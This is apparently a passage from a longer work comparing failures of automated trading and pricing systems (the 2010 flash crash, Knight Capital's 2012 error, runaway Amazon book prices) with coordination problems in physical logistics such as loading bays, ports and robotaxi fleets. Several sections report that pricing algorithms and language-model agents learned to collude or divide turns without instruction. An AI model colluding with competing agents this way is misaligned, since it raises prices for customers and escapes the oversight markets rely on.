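An experiment by Hammond and colleagues shows how specialized training can cause miscoordination. They trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which cars move right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. The two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. GPT-3.5 is long outdated, but a stronger model that had learned only one convention could make the same mistake.

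### The flash crash and the five-second pause

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, an American fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The value of an E-mini follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. According to the official report, which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote in *The Flash Crash*, the program was set to sell contracts at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

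Buyers were scarce that afternoon despite the high trading volume, which usually means there are plenty. Many of the contracts went to high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell within seconds and hold very little at any time. Soon these traders were selling the contracts to each other. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, they traded about 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds while adding only about 200 to their holdings.

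This created a feedback loop. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in a minute, the fund's program would sell 900 in the next. If the fast traders then resold contracts to each other until the volume reached 20,000, the program would sell 1,800, even though no lasting buyer had appeared. By 2:45:28, traders were offering to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

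At that moment the exchange's software stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds, during which traders could still enter, change and cancel orders. Trading then restarted with an auction, as it does every morning. Prices stabilized and soon began to recover. The fund's program kept selling until 2:51, while prices rose, so the pause must have worked by bringing in buyers rather than by removing the seller.

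The pause applied only to the E-mini, and many individual shares kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, which briefly erased about $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney (2010). By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fast traders' behavior didn't change during the crash. The fast traders and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb the fund's 75,000. Programs that had worked well on the previous three days failed when one very large seller entered the market. Hammond and colleagues attribute the crash to feedback between systems and to the links among them. Both can cause trouble whatever the systems' goals are.

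### Knight Capital's missing update

The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 2012 without any misunderstanding between companies. The US securities regulator traced the errors in the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013):

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function of its order software but left the code on its servers.
2. In 2005 it moved the counter that told this function when a customer's order was complete, and didn't test the function again.
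3. In July 2012 it reused the function's on-switch for a new feature. A technician copied the new code to seven servers and missed the eighth.

On August 1, the eighth server received orders with the switch on and started the old function. With no working counter, it bought and sold the same shares over and over. In 45 minutes, Knight's software turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

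While the software was still trading, Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, which made those servers run the old function too. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but nothing stopped the orders when the account exceeded it. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million.

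This was a fault in one company's software, not miscoordination, conflict or collusion, but it still affected other traders. In 37 stocks, prices moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Similarly, a carrier whose software repeated a booking thousands of times could fill every bay in a city without any failure in negotiation.

### Prices that climb without a buyer, and prices that stay high

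In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon each offered a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, just low enough to be the cheapest. The other's program set its price at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Michael Eisen, the biologist who noticed this, suspected that the second seller had no copy and would have to buy one to fill an order, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*.

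Either rule would have been harmless against a fixed price. Together, they multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, each time both programs ran. On April 18 the price reached $23,698,655.93. *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (Anderson, 2011) reports that the first seller then cut its price to $106.23, and the second seller's program responded with $134.97.

The programs updated their prices only about once a day, according to Techdirt's *The Infinite Loop Of Algorithmic Pricing On Amazon*. At that rate, the price would take 51 days to climb from $134.97 to its peak, compared with 51 seconds at one update a second. A maximum price in either program would have stopped the climb regardless of how often they updated.

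The booksellers presumably gained nothing, since nobody is known to have paid millions for the book. But pricing programs can also learn to keep prices high profitably. Suppose two gas stations each earn €100 a day at a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns €150 that day, but if the other responds with two days of low prices, each earns only €40 a day during that time. Undercutting then brings in €230 over three days, while keeping the high price brings in €300. Simple learning programs can discover this by trial and error, without exchanging messages with their competitors, as Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in simulations in 2020.

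Evidence also comes from real gas stations in Germany, many of which began using adaptive pricing software in 2017. Hammond and colleagues report that margins then rose by 9% where stations had competitors, and by 28% in areas with exactly two stations. The original study, by Stephanie Assad and colleagues, found the 28% increase only where both stations had adopted such software. This suggests that margins rose because competition weakened rather than because the software forecast demand better. The researchers had to infer from price patterns which stations used the software, so the figures are less certain than they look.

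Carriers' bidding software could learn to do the same at the supermarket's bay, by keeping bids low instead of prices high. The AI agents that shared a computer in the *SCARCE* experiment of October 2026 agreed to take turns without being told to. *Institutional AI* (2026), a study of collusion among language models that act as competing sellers, summarizes proposed remedies from human markets, including sanctions, audits and rewards for whistleblowers. It lists as an open problem how to separate harmful collusion from useful cooperation. This would be difficult in logistics, because carriers arranging to swap parcels, which saves fuel, may send much the same messages as carriers dividing up customers, which raises prices.

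### Races to be first

When a share's price changes in one market, offers in other markets are briefly out of date. Fast traders rush to accept the old offers, and those who made the offers rush to cancel them. An exchange handles messages one at a time, so whoever's message arrives first gets the whole profit.

*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) measured these races on the London Stock Exchange. It used data that included failed attempts, whereas ordinary market data show only the winners. The sample covers 43 trading days in 2015 and 2.2 billion messages, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

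Aquilina and colleagues found an average of 537 races a day in the shares of each of the 100 largest companies. The winner typically beat the next trader by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. An average race was worth about £2, but races made up about 22% of trading volume. Extrapolated to stock markets worldwide, the winnings come to about $5 billion a year. Six firms won 82% of the races.

They discuss a remedy called the frequent batch auction, in which the exchange collects orders for a short interval and processes them together, so that arriving a few microseconds earlier no longer helps. They estimate that ending the races would reduce investors' trading costs, measured by the gap between buying and selling prices, by 17%.

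AI agents can reward speed even when the market's rules don't. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which AI assistants shop on behalf of customers and other agents represent businesses such as restaurants. An assistant can search for businesses, exchange messages with them, receive offers and pay, and it doesn't have to accept the first offer.

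In the experiment, leading models came close to the best possible outcome for customers when search results were ideal, but their performance fell sharply as the market grew. All the models favored the first offer so strongly that a fast response was worth 10 to 30 times as much as better quality. Any business that sells to such assistants therefore has reason to answer quickly instead of improving its offer. The models tested were from 2025, and newer ones may favor the first offer less.

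A store that let a language model choose among carriers could therefore end up with the carrier that has the fastest server. Ordinary code could collect bids until 7:30, shuffle them and then pass them to the model. This would remove the reward for speed, but the model might still tend to choose the first bid on the list.

### Ships that couldn't unload

Congestion at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach shows how delay spreads when the things waiting take up space. Before the pandemic, container ships rarely waited there. The Marine Exchange of Southern California, which tracks ship traffic, counted more than 70 in the queue in September 2021 and a peak of 109 in January 2022. The queue did not disappear until late 2022.

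Imports had risen beyond what the ports, trucks and warehouses could handle. The shortages then reinforced each other:

1. Full warehouses left loaded containers standing on their chassis, the wheeled frames that trucks pull.
2. Truckers without a free chassis couldn't collect more containers, so the terminals filled up.
3. Full terminals unloaded ships more slowly and turned away empty containers.
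4. The empties stayed on their chassis, which made the shortage in the second step worse.

This resembles a deadlock, except that some cargo always kept moving. Truckers needed an appointment to free the chassis under an empty container, but terminals with unused appointments couldn't fill them with truckers who had no chassis. No company could break this loop alone, because the terminals, chassis, trucks and warehouses had different owners.

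The original queue rule also gave captains a reason to sail fast and then wait at anchor, because a ship got its place by arriving near the port. In November 2021 the shipping industry switched to a rule based on when a ship had left its previous port. Ships could then sail slowly or wait far out at sea without losing their place. The new rule moved many ships away from the crowded coast, but the queue kept growing because the rule didn't speed up unloading.

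This system shows that good information about a queue isn't enough to end it. People ran the system, so it isn't evidence of how machines negotiate.

### When a whole fleet stops

On the night of March 31, 2026, more than 100 robotaxis stopped at once in the Chinese city of Wuhan, as Spooky (2026) reports in *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously*. All belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the technology company Baidu. Some passengers were stuck for up to 90 minutes because they couldn't open the doors or were afraid to step into heavy traffic. The cause was still unclear nine days later.

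Waymo had a different problem in San Francisco on July 4, 2026. Dozens of its cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks show, and some lost power and needed towing, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes cars that drained their batteries while idling and then blocked traffic for hours. These cars couldn't move even when the road ahead cleared.

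Cars with the same software also share its faults. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis because they might drive past ramp closures into construction zones, according to *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026). If five companies' robotaxis share a street, they are less likely to all stop for the same reason, but there are more pairs of designs that might conflict.

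### Differences between a market and a loading bay

The table compares software markets with machines at docks and on streets.

| | Software markets | Docks and streets |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Knight's software made about 1,500 trades a second | A bay with ten-minute slots handles six vans an hour, but its booking software can be as fast as a market |
| Reversibility | Exchanges can cancel trades, but usually do so only if the price was absurd | A company can refund money but can't restore spoiled food |
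| Stopping | Stops further losses, but the owner keeps what it has bought | Safe only if the machine is out of the way and nobody depends on it moving |
| Spread of delay | Little, because orders don't block each other; price shocks spread within seconds | Through occupied space and missed slots, over hours or months |
| Identity | The exchange can identify every account, though other traders can't | A camera can record a van, but the store still has to check whom it works for |
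| Intervention | The exchange can stop everyone at once | Each owner controls its own machines, and somebody may have to come in person |

Identity is harder to establish in online markets that lack an exchange's strict admission rules. A seller whom others avoid can open a new account in minutes, while a carrier that registers a new company also needs a van.

### Do slow systems fail more gently?

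One argument says that physical systems should cause less trouble than markets because they are slow:

1. The harm from a fault grows with the number of wrong actions before someone stops it.
2. Physical machines act much more slowly than trading programs.
3. People therefore have time to notice a fault and stop it.
4. So faults in physical systems do less harm.

Knight's losses were so large largely because it took so many wrong actions. It made 4 million trades in 45 minutes, a period in which a bay would complete four or five handovers. But in a bay, one wrong action is enough to injure a person, and the harm from a blocked exit depends on how long it lasts, so a van that does nothing for two hours can hold up dozens of others.

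Individual physical machines act more slowly than software, but a fleet can make the same mistake in a hundred places at once, as in Wuhan. The software that books their slots is also fast. A faulty program could reserve every bay in a region before the first van left its depot, and because the vans are slow, people would only take longer to notice.

The claim about people is the weakest. The book's price rose for weeks before either seller corrected it, because nobody was watching. Knight's staff made their problem worse even though they were watching. Time helps only when someone has a reliable alarm, a correct explanation of the problem and the authority to act. At an unstaffed bay, that person may also be half an hour's drive away.

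The argument does support the narrower conclusion that a bad negotiation at a bay will probably affect only a few deliveries before someone can intervene, provided the fault isn't in software shared by many sites. It gives no reason to expect each of those failures to be mild.

### Do stopped machines make failures worse?

The opposite argument starts from the space that machines take up:

1. A stopped program gets out of the way, but a stopped machine still occupies its space.
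2. Machines that can't pass it stop too, and block others in turn.
3. An exchange can cancel a bad trade, but nobody can cancel a bad transfer of goods.
4. So physical systems fail worse than markets.

The July 4 traffic jam and the van that can't leave the bay both support the point about space, but the harm depends on where the machine stops. A robot stopped in a recess or a van stopped in a parking lot is as harmless as a stopped program usually is. Stopping a program doesn't always end the problem, though. When Knight's software stopped, the firm still held about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owed others worth $3.15 billion that it had sold without owning.

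Whether a blockage spreads depends on spare room. If a street has two lanes and the next bay is free, a broken-down van doesn't delay others for long. The ports had almost no spare room in 2021, so each delay caused another.

Trades aren't always easier to undo than physical transfers. Exchanges canceled the most extreme trades of the flash crash, but after Knight's error they canceled trades in only a few of the 154 stocks, and Knight had to bear the rest. Some physical transfers are easy to undo. If the robot takes a crate of canned soup by mistake, it can put the crate back. But it can't undo the transfer if food has warmed up, something has broken or someone has been injured. Lost time can't be recovered either, so a carrier that missed its 11:00 customer can't go back and make that delivery.

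Which kind of failure is worse also depends on whether it is measured in money or duration. A fault at a single loading bay could not come close to losing Knight's $460 million, but physical disruption can last much longer. The flash crash was over in about 36 minutes, while the port queue lasted more than a year. The two arguments are therefore compatible, because a physical fault usually does its damage more slowly, but its effects can continue long after the fault is gone.

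### The same faulty rule in two places

Suppose a programmer mistakenly reverses a sign in a negotiating program, so that after each refusal it asks for a little more instead of a little less and never reaches an agreement. One company runs the program in an online market for advertising space, and a carrier runs it in vans at a row of ten loading bays.

The online market handles a million negotiations an hour, and the faulty program takes part in a tenth of them. Each failed negotiation ends automatically after one second. Every hour, 100,000 spaces go unsold, but the other 900,000 deals go through. If each deal is worth one cent to the two sides together, the fault costs €1,000 an hour, and only the company using the program and its trading partners lose money.

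Fifty vans arrive at the bays each hour and need ten minutes each, which takes up 500 of the 600 available minutes of bay time. The faulty program again handles a tenth of the negotiations, so it prevents only five agreements an hour. But each of those five vans is already in a bay and stays there for an hour, until a worker arrives and resolves the problem.

The vans now need 45 × 10 + 5 × 60 = 750 minutes of bay time per hour. Once this pattern settles, stuck vans occupy about four of the ten bays at any time. The row serves only 40 vans an hour, so the queue grows by ten vans an hour. After two more hours, 20 vans are waiting, at a total cost of €40 a minute. About 18 of them have working software. If the street has room for only 20, the next van blocks the exit, and vans that have finished can't leave.

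The result depends heavily on how soon the worker comes. If each faulty van occupied a bay for 30 minutes, the row would need 600 minutes of bay time per hour and could just keep up on average. A rule that ended every negotiation after five minutes and unloaded the van on default terms would work better, because each faulty van would then need 15 minutes and the row would need 525 minutes per hour.

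If the error instead makes the program accept every offer, the online company makes 100,000 bad deals an hour, and each one may be binding. At the bays, the carrier overpays for five handovers an hour, but the vans unload and leave on time. A fault that makes agreement too easy is therefore more dangerous online than at the bays, and the reverse is true of a fault that prevents agreement. In both the flash crash and Knight's error, programs traded far too readily, so these cases are poor guides to what happens when vans do not move.

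### Market safeguards at a loading bay

Limits on price are the easiest safeguard to copy. Under "limit up-limit down" rules, trades can't take place outside a band around recent prices. A spokesman for the trading platform BATS considered such rules more effective than pauses at preventing clearly mistaken trades, according to the Associated Press (2010). US stock exchanges later adopted them. The supermarket's booking system could refuse any bid above €100 for an earlier slot, which would block the mistaken bid of €4,000 described earlier but not the one of €60.

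Checks on a program's output also transfer well from markets to logistics. American brokers must have controls that block orders that exceed preset limits or look like duplicates. According to the SEC, Knight lacked a control that compared the orders leaving its software with those that had entered it. A carrier could similarly compare its reservations with its deliveries, and automatically stop booking when it has more slots than vans. The store should also run its own check, since a carrier that hoards slots on purpose won't install one.

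Batch processing suits slots that many carriers want. If bookings for the next day open at 6:00, the store can collect requests until 6:10 and then allocate the slots by auction or lottery, so carriers would have no reason to buy faster computers. Batch processing is less suitable for a van that is already at the gate, where ten minutes of waiting costs €20.

A trading pause works for bookings but not directly for vehicles. The five-second pause was safe because waiting orders take up no physical space. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that some members of the committee that reviewed the crash thought five seconds might be too short after major news. It would certainly be too short at the bays. If the vans are on average half an hour away when the store stops accepting them, about 25 are already on the road. The store therefore has to stop new departures early, let the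 machines inside finish, and have somewhere for the vans on the road to park.

Waymo tried something similar on November 18, 2026. It reduced its fleet before a storm reached the San Francisco area and then suspended the service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. One car still blocked a flooded intersection, and another broke down elsewhere. Reducing the fleet presumably prevented some obstructions, but there is no count of how many more cars would have stalled otherwise.

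Knight's failure also suggests how to introduce new software. A second technician should check every update, and a fleet should receive it in stages. If an update fails on a van, the driving software must still be able to reach a parking space. Carriers would also have to test their vans with other companies' robots. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), tests of single agents can't predict collusion or failures that spread from one agent to another.

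In physical logistics, cancelling a trade can reverse only the payment, so the goods need a separate plan, such as storing a disputed crate in a cooled locker until the dispute is settled.

The exchange itself is the hardest safeguard to copy. It admits the traders, receives their messages, and can stop all of them with one command. A supermarket could do much of this at its own bays by making compliance a condition of delivery, but it has no such power over the street outside, where the queue would form. The city could close the street or tow a van away. To stop all the vans with one command, though, it would need a way to reach every carrier's fleet manager at once, and the carriers would have to agree in advance which commands their vans will obey.
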